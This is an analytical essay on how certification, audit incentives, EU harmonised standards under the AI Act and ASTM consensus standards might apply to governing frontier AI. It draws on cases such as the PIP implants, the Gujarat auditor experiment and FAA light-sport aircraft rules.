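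There is not yet enough experience to show whether developers certified to ISO/IEC 42001 are safer. Accredited certification began only in 2024–2025, and *LAAF* (2026) describes the evidence on the standard's adoption as thin. Research on AI audits is only slightly more developed. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that cover whole AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification, and more than half did not specify who the auditor should be. The better evidence on what certification shows comes from older standards.

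### Do certified companies perform better?

In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California and compared those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive. Among the survivors, the adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

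The results for ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, are also encouraging. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after controlling for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record. Like ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 14001 sets requirements for management and leaves performance targets to the organisation, so a standard of this kind can apparently change an organisation's performance as well as its paperwork.

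Neither study was an experiment, and well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification. Statistical adjustment removes this difference only as far as the researchers can measure it. The outcomes studied also differ from the ones that matter most for frontier AI. A factory pollutes every day, so a modest average improvement is valuable. An AI developer that manages nine models well can still cause a catastrophe if its tenth helps someone make a biological weapon.

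### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. EU medical device law required an independent body to approve and monitor PIP's quality system, and the company had hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. French inspectors discovered the substitution in 2010, after women in many countries had received the implants.

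According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight monitoring visits to the company between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The court held that EU law at the time did not generally require certifiers to do these things or to make unannounced visits, but did require them to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

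Purchase records could have shown what the company was buying, and a laboratory could have tested an implant from a shop or hospital, but the procedures did not routinely require either check. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, closed much of this gap by requiring unannounced audits at least once every five years, with tests of sample devices.

The comparable danger for AI is that the model customers use may differ from the one the auditors read about, even without fraud. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside evaluators access to reassess them. Changing the software around a model, or how much computing power it uses to answer, can affect what it can do.

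### The Gujarat experiment

TÜV Rheinland failed to discover what PIP was hiding. Auditors can also report something false when they know the truth or have avoided finding it out. The best evidence of this comes from *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India.

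From 1996, plants in Gujarat, India, with high pollution potential had to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air emissions and waste water. The system had safeguards that resemble those for certifiers. Audit teams had to meet technical requirements and renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

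The researchers and the state regulator randomly chose about half of the plants for a different system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
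- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To check how honest the ordinary system was, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of the plants that had stayed in it. They found that 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant to be within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of readings exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors also reported 73% of readings as just below the limit, between three-quarters of it and the full amount, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

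Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully where they were randomly assigned and centrally paid. This is the most useful result for designing AI audits, because it suggests that the incentives mattered and that the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. At plants in the new system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings lay just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

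The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own network, gives the reduction as 28%. The regulator reformed its system in 2015, and software now assigns auditors to plants at random across the state.

The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, better-paid auditors could still take bribes, and back-checks would achieve less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win work. They also caution that their results may not hold in other industries.

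Two differences matter in applying the Gujarat results to AI. First, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity at about one in ten of the plants that submitted audits in the year before the experiment, so the dirtiest plants had reason to fear accurate reports. Accurate reports on AI developers would achieve less if no authority acted on them. Second, pollution readings are easy to check because another engineer can sample the same chimney, whereas two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company's risk criteria are good enough.

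### Designing a better certificate

The Gujarat results most clearly support stopping developers from choosing and paying their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues point out that ISO 14001 certification uses the same arrangement as Gujarat's old system. ISO/IEC 42001 certification does too. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI audits could instead be funded by insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy. They recommend more research before choosing a model, because evidence on the alternatives is limited.

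Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on specialised safety evaluations of frontier AI, and few of them could test a model for biological-weapons risks. A developer may also reasonably object to giving a stranger access to its secrets. An accreditation body could approve a short list of evaluators with the necessary skills and security, and a regulator could then assign them. Even with a list of only four or five, an evaluator would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill for its next contract.

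Random re-checks would work much better for model tests than for audits of management systems, because they need something that a second team can repeat. The developer would have to keep the exact version that the first team tested and record the settings and how much effort went into drawing out its abilities. The second team could then repeat part of the test without warning. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could order the re-checks and use the results to decide which auditors stay on the list.

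A certificate should also state publicly what the auditors examined. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, they can rule out serious deception by the company. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. Reports would state the level, the scope and the conditions under which the findings hold, and the findings would lapse when those conditions changed. Customers could then see that a major update had ended a certificate's validity, which addresses much of the concern that certificates for models go out of date.

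The remaining change is to test the model itself. Certifiers could do this within the existing system, because ISO/IEC 42006 allows a management-system certificate to form part of a wider scheme for certifying products, processes or services under ISO/IEC 17065. A scheme for frontier models could require the developer to have a certified management system and the model to pass a biological-weapons test.

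The scheme should keep the management system, because a model test cannot show whether thieves could copy the weights or whether managers would listen to a warning from their own staff. Brundage and colleagues rightly want auditors to examine the whole company for this reason, including models it uses only internally. But the scheme would also need an agreed test and a limit, and a certifier has no authority to impose either on a developer that prefers the ordinary certificate.

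## The EU AI Act and standards with legal effect

A law can supply the authority that certifiers lack. The European Union has combined laws and standards in this way since 1985. Legislators set "essential requirements" for products such as toys and lifts, and European standards bodies work out the technical details. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, extends this method to AI.

The first standards under the Act concern high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Among other duties, providers must manage risks, use suitable data, allow people to oversee the system and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act gives no figure for this, so companies need a standard to tell whether their systems are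 accurate enough.

### From request to presumption

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission explained this process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies. For AI it chose the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. Their members are national standards bodies.
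2. Experts whom the national bodies appoint draft the text in a joint committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, founded in June 2021. Commission officials attend and explain the law, but they do not draft or vote.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. The members then normally hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its own request. It looks for wording that leaves room for arbitrary choices and for tests that another tester could not reproduce.
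5. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Providers that follow the standard then have a presumption of conformity. Authorities must treat them as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers, unless there is evidence that they do not.

Using the standard remains voluntary, but for some systems it affects who checks them. A provider of a facial recognition system may assess the system itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards, but otherwise needs an outside body. For most other sensitive uses, such as hiring, the provider assesses its own system either way.

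Unlike ISO's members, CEN's members must adopt each European standard nationally and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

### One finished standard in more than three years

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, over a year before the Act was final, with a deadline of April 2025, which JTC 21 missed. An amended request in June 2025 extended the deadline to August, and JTC 21 missed that too, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

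The early start probably caused some delay, because the drafters were working from requirements that legislators were still changing. But the drafts also had other problems. About a dozen officials reviewed them all in February 2025 and criticised the level of detail, the scope of individual standards and the way the standards fitted together. Two months before the first deadline, the committee had still not settled the basic structure.

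JTC 21 also could not adopt ISO's work unchanged. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 was an obvious candidate for this requirement, but the European Commission judged it unsuitable because of "foundational differences" over the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system.

ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects older applicants harms them, even though it may barely affect its maker's objectives. The Act does not let the maker decide how much that harm matters.

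JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, which applies to providers in every sector. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 and published it in July (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The presumption of conformity took effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). Companies that use ISO/IEC 42001 can build on their existing system, and *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a guide from Britain's national standards body, BSI, points them to a mapping between that system and the Act's duties.

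As of late October 2026, EN 18286 is the only finished harmonised standard for the Act. A provider that follows it can have its management procedures presumed compliant, but gets no presumption that its system is accurate or that people can oversee it effectively. The first standard with legal force therefore has the same limitation as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which also covers management procedures rather than the AI system itself.

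In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the rest by asking JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They aimed to have the standards ready in the last quarter of 2026, although the first high-risk duties were due to start that August. The boards also cut the number of stages before publication. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, the law firm CMS reported. Their concern was reasonable, since a small group is faster partly because fewer people can object.

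### Why the Commission did not write the rules itself

Legislators had prepared for a failure of this kind. Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", its own technical rules, which give the same presumption of conformity. It may do so only if it does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time and the standards bodies have refused a request, missed the deadline, or delivered standards that do not fulfil the request or that neglect fundamental rights.

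JTC 21 had missed its second deadline by August 2025. Six months later, the European Commission said it still had no plans for common specifications and might issue guidance instead. The Commission preferred to support JTC 21, whose standards would reflect current practice and a consensus among companies and civil society. It would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

This preference is understandable, because common specifications would have needed many of the same scarce experts. But it weakened them as a fallback, since a standards body has less reason to hurry when it knows the Commission is unlikely to take over the work. Providers had neither harmonised standards nor common specifications as the start date approached.

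### The Digital Omnibus

The legislators responded by changing the dates through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

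Missing standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. The recitals, which give the legislators' reasons, also mention the lack of common specifications and guidance, and the slow creation of national authorities. The Commission could have done something about the specifications and guidance. Still, the missing standards caused companies real difficulty. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 European organisations, calls harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance.

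The Commission first proposed to link the start of the duties to the readiness of standards and other support. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Fixed dates are safer because, under the Commission's proposal, a company that disliked the law could have tried to delay it by slowing the drafting of standards.

The sixteen-month delay also lets more systems qualify for a lasting exemption. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can generally keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also criticises the Omnibus, but she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only gained time.

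### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, including frontier models, and its duties have applied since August 2025. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

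Harmonised standards could also give providers of general-purpose AI models a presumption of conformity, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote it in less than a year, with comments from about 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

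OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No leading Chinese developer was on the initial list. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties, but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

The code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard. Signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a standard exists, but it gives no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through an implementing act, because the legislators thought the codes' limited legal effect made such approval unnecessary.

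The code requires more than ISO/IEC 42001 for the biological-weapons test. Signatories must assess whether a model could help someone make such weapons, define measurable levels of risk, and decide whether the risk is acceptable before they release the model. They must normally involve independent evaluators and send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company still proposes its own risk limit, but a public authority can now examine it and object.

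Some of the code is also open to interpretation. Under one commitment, providers allocate responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. More than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analysed what this commitment meant and offered a detailed checklist. Experts can write a flexible code quickly, but companies may then need further guidance to apply it.

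Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the chapter through the AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, a much bigger threat than losing an ISO certificate.

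The Omnibus also widened the AI Office's powers over products. With some exceptions, the Office alone now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group develops both, and it can inspect premises as part of this supervision. One authority can therefore examine both a chatbot and the model behind it, which helps when an accident could have started in either. By October 2026 the rules faced their first enforcement test, over incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

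### Private committees and public law

Drafting standards for high-risk systems involves value judgements. An unelected committee may have to decide how much worse a hiring tool can perform for women than for men, or let each company decide. Either choice affects people's rights.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over stone that had damaged a building in Ireland, the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law, so the court can interpret it. The judgment also stressed the Commission's duty to monitor the standards bodies' work closely.

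*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) arose after two non-profits asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and it refused in order to protect commercial interests. The court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to find out what the law requires.

The European Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards for AI, but only after it has cited them. It considers drafts and minutes outside EU law and says releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The public can comment on drafts during the enquiry but has a right to a copy of the standard only once the text is final.

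Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public.

In reply, the Commission cited a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But an independent consultant may have industry clients, and outsiders cannot check this because the committee's online platform records only which national body appointed each expert.

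The case for expert drafting is still strong. Legislators could not have written reproducible tests for dozens of kinds of AI system, and companies know how their systems fail. Detailed rules in the Act would also have been hard to update. Outside groups also take an active part in standards work. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. The EU also funds consumer, environmental and trade union groups to participate. The consumer group ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year for standards work on all subjects.

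The Commission also argued against applying the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to have no conflicts of interest. These rules would exclude AI companies and their expertise. This is a good reason to allow industry experts, but it doesn't justify keeping their employers secret, because publishing affiliations would let outsiders judge a committee's balance without removing anyone from it.

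The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took a similar middle position in November 2026. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission's review of finished standards was meaningful, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. In October, the Commission had proposed its own reforms to make European standardisation faster and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

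### Adding legal force to the ISO model

Legal force addresses one of ISO's main weaknesses in AI, which is that few companies adopt its standards. A presumption of conformity gives a company a reason to follow a standard even if no customer asks for it. But legal force also makes delay more serious. A late voluntary standard from ISO leaves companies without guidance, whereas JTC 21's delay led the EU to postpone legal duties meant to protect people.

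A legislature that wanted to use this model for frontier AI should therefore set a fixed start date and begin work on the fallback at the same time as the standard. The Code of Practice could serve as that fallback, since most leading Western developers have already signed at least its safety chapter. The Commission could then request standards one at a time, as test methods mature.

For biological weapons, JTC 21 could standardise the test while the AI Office kept any dangerous material confidential. Legislators should still set the limit, since JTC 21 has struggled to agree even on technical requirements for much more ordinary systems.

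Even a good European standard would have limited reach. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply only if a provider places its model on the EU market. The Act may therefore not require a developer in California or Beijing to test a new model that it uses only for its own research, however dangerous the model is.

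## ASTM, where experts vote and regulators make standards binding

Companies, universities, government agencies, consumer groups and individual engineers can all join ASTM International's committees directly, whereas a company that wants to influence an ISO standard has to persuade a national body. ASTM is a private association in West Conshohocken, Pennsylvania, and its standards are voluntary, like ISO's, but American regulators have turned many of them into law. The regulators' experience with toys and light aircraft gives a fair idea of how the same arrangement might work for AI.

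### Who may join and who may vote

Under ASTM International's *Regulations Governing ASTM Technical Committees* (2023), a committee may admit anyone who represents makers, users, regulators or buyers of the things it covers, and anyone who can document relevant expertise. There is no limit on the number of members. Visitors may attend technical meetings for free, and people can help draft a standard in a task group without joining ASTM.

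Votes are harder to get because each "voting interest" has only one official vote. If a company sends ten engineers to a committee, only one of their votes counts towards the thresholds. The other nine may still vote and object, and the committee must consider what they write. The rule has a gap because a subsidiary with a distinctly separate interest can have its own vote, and ASTM's examples of subsidiaries include the research and marketing departments of a single corporation. A committee on frontier AI would need to define voting interests more tightly in its bylaws, which ASTM allows.

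Committees that write standards for anything offered for sale must also be balanced. ASTM classifies their members as producers, users, consumers or general interest, a group that includes many academics and testing laboratories. Producers with official votes may not outnumber the other three groups combined. When too many producers apply, the extra ones go on a waiting list, according to ASTM International's *Committee Balance and Voting Requirements*. A company that both sells and uses a product counts as a producer, and so does a consultant hired to represent a producer.

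A multinational therefore has less opportunity to multiply its influence at ASTM than at ISO, where it can press the same view through several national bodies. But ASTM does not give countries equal voting power. If a hundred Americans and two Kenyans hold official votes, the Americans have a hundred votes and the Kenyans have two. According to ASTM International's *News from the ASTM Board of Directors*, international members made up 23.7% of ASTM's membership in spring 2026, and government members 11.4%.

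### How a draft passes

A task group writes the draft and sends it to a subcommittee, which votes on it for at least 30 days. At least 60% of the official voting members must return their ballots, and two-thirds of the votes for or against must be in favour. The draft then goes to the main committee, where the 60% minimum still applies but support must reach 90%. Every ASTM member may vote in this second ballot on ASTM's website, but only the committee's official votes count towards the 90%.

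Anyone who votes against a draft must give written reasons, and the subcommittee must deal with each negative vote, including those from members without an official vote. ASTM International's *Balloting and Handling Negative Votes* (2026) lists five possible outcomes. The objector may withdraw the vote, with or without editorial changes in return. The subcommittee may find the objection unrelated to the draft and treat it as new business, or find it "not persuasive". Either finding needs a two-thirds vote and a stated reason, and the main committee must normally uphold it if the negative vote was cast in its ballot. Otherwise the objection counts as persuasive, and the draft comes off the ballot for more work.

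Suppose a committee votes on a method for testing how much language models help beginners with laboratory work.

| | Subcommittee | Main committee |
|---|---|---|
| Official voting members | 30 | 100 |
| Ballots returned | 24 (80%) | 70 (70%) |
| In favour | 16 | 60 |
| Against | 6 | 5 |
| Abstaining | 2 | 5 |
| Support among votes for or against | 72.7%: passes | 92.3%: passes |

The subcommittee finds the six objections from its own ballot unpersuasive, and the subcommittee and the main committee both reject the five from the main committee as unpersuasive. But a doctoral student who belongs to ASTM and has no official vote also objects, because developers could train their models on the test questions. Fourteen subcommittee members vote to find her objection unpersuasive and eight vote against. Because 63.6% is short of the required two-thirds, the draft comes off the ballot, even though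 more than nine-tenths of the main committee's votes supported it.

One strength of ASTM is that a committee must vote on the argument behind an objection, whereas at ISO the chair may record a sustained objection and carry on. Objectors who lose the vote can appeal to the nine-member Committee on Standards, but only on procedural grounds.

The 90% threshold is more worrying for AI. If 40 official members vote, five negative votes are enough to stop a draft. The balance rule prevents producers from pushing a standard through against everyone else, but if producers hold 20 of those 40 votes, a quarter of the producers can block it.

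IEEE, the electrical engineers' association, also lets people take part directly. Individuals vote in some projects, and companies and other organisations in others, with one vote each. At least 75% of the ballot group must respond, and 75% of the votes for or against must be in favour, so a small group of objectors has less power than at ASTM. IEEE has also done more on AI ethics, including IEEE 7000, a standard on addressing ethical concerns during system design. ASTM's main advantage is its long record with regulators. Cihon did not find a similar record for IEEE.

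### Whether ASTM's standards are international

WTO members must generally base technical regulations on international standards, but the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade does not list the bodies that can write them. In 2000 the WTO committee that oversees the agreement adopted six principles for developing international standards. Weiss (2016) lists them as openness, transparency, impartiality and consensus, relevance and effectiveness, coherence, and the "development dimension", which concerns the participation of poorer countries. He concludes that whether a standard is international depends on how it was developed, not on the name of the body that wrote it.

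The United States government agrees. ASTM International points out that the committee rejected a list of recognised bodies in 2002 and that ASTM has had individual members from 121 WTO countries.

The European Union's 2012 regulation on standardisation recognises only ISO, IEC and the ITU as international standardisation bodies. The best argument for this limit is that if any open association can write international standards, exporters may face several on the same subject, and the country with the most experts has the most influence. When countries send delegations to one body for each subject, exporters face a single standard and every country has an equal vote.

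The WTO's Appellate Body relied on the six principles in 2012, in a dispute over American "dolphin-safe" labels for tuna. It held that an organisation that countries could join only by invitation was not an international standardising body, and ASTM has no such restriction. The American reading also fits the agreement better, since governments could have listed the qualifying bodies but chose principles instead. The fairest criticism of ASTM's claim is that an association open to everyone can still draw most of its members from one country.

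For frontier AI, the dispute would matter most if ASTM and ISO published different tests. *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013), written by two WTO officials, explains that the agreement leaves governments some flexibility in choosing a standard. The United States could base a rule on ASTM's test and the EU could use ISO's, and both could say they were following an international standard. Developers would then have to take both tests, or could choose the easier one wherever a regulator accepted either.

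### How American law uses private standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where they can. An agency may write its own standard if the private one would be inconsistent with the law or impractical, but it must explain the choice to the White House budget office. That office's Circular A-119 sets out the detailed policy and defines a consensus body as one with openness, balance, due process and a way to appeal. This definition closely matches ASTM's rules.

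The Act does not give an agency authority over a new subject. An agency that already has authority to regulate usually cites a dated edition of a standard in its regulation, so a newer edition has no legal effect until the agency adopts it, unless Congress has provided otherwise.

American courts have faced the same problem of access as European ones. ASTM and other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org, one of the non-profits in the EU case on toy standards, for posting their standards online. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that copyright law allowed the group to post standards free of charge if the government had incorporated them into law. ASTM still holds the copyright, and the aviation regulator refers manufacturers to ASTM when they need a standard.

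### Toys

ASTM F963, a toy safety standard, was voluntary until 2008, when Congress made the 2007 edition mandatory in the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act after recalls of imported toys with lead paint. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) enforces the standard. Manufacturers and importers must have toys tested by laboratories that the CPSC accepts. The CPSC's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024) set out the requirements for accrediting laboratories to test against a new edition.

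Unusually, Congress also let revisions take effect by default. ASTM must notify the CPSC when it revises F963. The new edition becomes law 180 days later unless the CPSC decides within 90 days that the revision "does not improve the safety" of the toys it covers.

ASTM gave notice of the 2023 edition on 23 October 2023, according to the Federal Register (2024). The CPSC allowed it to proceed, and it became mandatory on 20 April 2024, 180 days after the notice. The European Commission, by contrast, faces no deadline after which its silence counts as approval of a harmonised standard.

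The CPSC reviews the revisions it receives. In 2017, its staff advised accepting that year's edition "with one exception" (Pollitzer and DiMatteo, *Proposed Revision of ASTM F963 Mandatory Toy Standard*, 2017). The CPSC can also write its own requirements. The 2023 edition had no specific performance requirements for neck floats, the inflatable rings that hold a baby's head above water, so the CPSC issued a rule for them (CPSC, *Mandatory Toy Safety Standards*).

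This is the most useful American precedent for tests that need frequent updates. A legislature could set the basic duty once and let new test methods take effect within six months, without waiting for a regulator to start a new rule each time. This works only if the regulator has people who can judge a revision in 90 days. A toy regulator can examine a new limit on noise or small parts fairly quickly, but a change to a test for biological-weapons assistance might need months of experiments. For such changes, the old test should stay in force until the regulator approves the new one.

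### Light-sport aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been more trusting with small recreational aircraft. It approves the design and production system of an airliner, but has approved neither for light-sport aircraft since it created that category in 2004. Instead, the manufacturer declares that each aircraft meets consensus standards that the FAA has accepted, which have come from ASTM's committee F37.

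In the declaration, the manufacturer states that the aircraft matches its design data, that it has passed ground and flight tests, and that the company will monitor and correct safety problems after the sale. The manufacturer also agrees to give the FAA unrestricted access to its facilities. An FAA inspector or designee checks the finished aircraft before issuing a certificate, but under the original policy, the inspector or designee relied on the declaration to decide whether the aircraft met the standards.

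To check how well this worked, an FAA team visited 14 manufacturers and 16 distributors in the United States between September 2008 and March 2009. The FAA (2010) concluded that most of the 30 facilities could not fully demonstrate that they were able to comply with certain standards. Some manufacturers lacked ordinary quality controls, and many had no system for correcting recurring faults. Companies and the FAA's own designees had misunderstood the rules. The report recommended reconsidering the policy of relying solely on manufacturers' declarations.

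Some companies had signed declarations for work they could not do. *Issuance of Special Airworthiness Certificates for Light-Sport Category Aircraft*, a 2012 policy notice in the Federal Register, described aircraft that arrived from abroad in pieces and whose American assemblers declared themselves the manufacturers. Makers in countries without an aviation agreement with the United States sent their aircraft through a country that had one, where someone else signed the declaration.

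The aircraft may still have been safe, since a company can build a sound aeroplane and keep poor records. The team found the companies cooperative and keen to build safe aircraft, and AVweb's *FAA Review Raises Issues With LSA System* reported that the FAA and the federal accident investigators were generally satisfied with the industry's safety record. But the FAA could not use the declarations to tell which aeroplanes were sound, which was their purpose. Regulators of light aircraft can also judge safety from years of accident data, but regulators of frontier AI cannot wait for accidents to find out whether models might help cause a pandemic.

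In 2013 the FAA set up an audit programme in which its inspectors visit manufacturers and check their work against the standards. Serious findings can stop an aircraft from getting its certificate. Under the FAA's *Special Light-Sport Aircraft Audit Program* (2025), auditors should not examine facilities whose aircraft they have certified. Manufacturers normally get at least 30 days' notice, though the FAA can arrange an immediate audit after an accident or a warning.

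### What the 2025 rule changed

The FAA's 2025 MOSAIC rule removed the category's weight limit and allowed aeroplanes with up to four seats, according to DLA Piper's *FAA issues final MOSAIC rule* (2025). The changes to certification took effect on 24 July 2026.

Manufacturers still declare their own compliance. The FAA's *MOSAIC Rule Frequently Asked Questions* explains that employees who assess compliance must now be trained, and that the person who signs the declaration must be both trained and certified. A manufacturer must tell the FAA at least six months before it delivers a new model, so that the agency can schedule an audit. But the FAA may do the audit only if it has the resources, and audits by independent firms remain voluntary.

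The training requirement is a sensible response to the misunderstandings of 2010, but it does much less about a manufacturer that understands the standard and has a commercial reason to overlook a problem. The FAA has extended self-declaration to heavier aircraft without requiring an outside check, so buyers have to do some of the checking. The FAA advises them to ask manufacturers for training records and audit reports.

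The FAA's acceptance of ASTM's new standards for aeroplanes, gliders, gyroplanes and powered-lift aircraft took effect on 16 July 2026, eight days before manufacturers needed them, according to AVweb's *FAA Accepts New MOSAIC Light-Sport Standards*. ASTM wrote one main standard for each type of aircraft, and each main standard refers to separate standards for areas such as engines, fuel systems and structures. This arrangement would suit AI testing well because a committee can revise one standard without reopening the rest.

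JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, has done much worse at meeting its deadlines, but the comparison is a little unfair because ASTM's committee had earlier standards and more than twenty years of experience with light-sport aircraft to build on. Even so, the FAA had accepted no standard that would let aircraft in these four categories qualify as having simplified flight controls, so manufacturers could not use that part of the new rule.

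### What ASTM does on AI

ASTM has no standards for testing the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. Its AI work concerns particular products and industries.

ASTM's main new effort is committee F50, on AI in manufacturing systems, which ASTM International (2026) announced in April. ASTM International's *Committee F50 Scope* covers safety, governance and testing, but only for AI in manufacturing environments. In late May, ASTM International's *Committee F50 on Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing Systems* listed 55 members and no standards. The committee held its founding meeting in June. By August it had working subcommittees on terminology, data, critical requirements and planning, according to CESMII's *Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing Systems*. It had also attracted more than 100 organisations from over 20 countries, according to Processing Magazine's *ASTM International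 launches critical and emerging technologies division*.

Older committees have begun to cover AI within their existing subjects. *Standards for the AI Boom* (Hunt, 2026) describes a standard for cameras that detect a drowning swimmer and raise an alarm within 30 seconds. A guide to connected consumer products covers hazards such as a delivery robot that fails to recognise a pedestrian. Other committees have written technical reports on autonomy in aviation and drafted a guide to hiring that covers AI.

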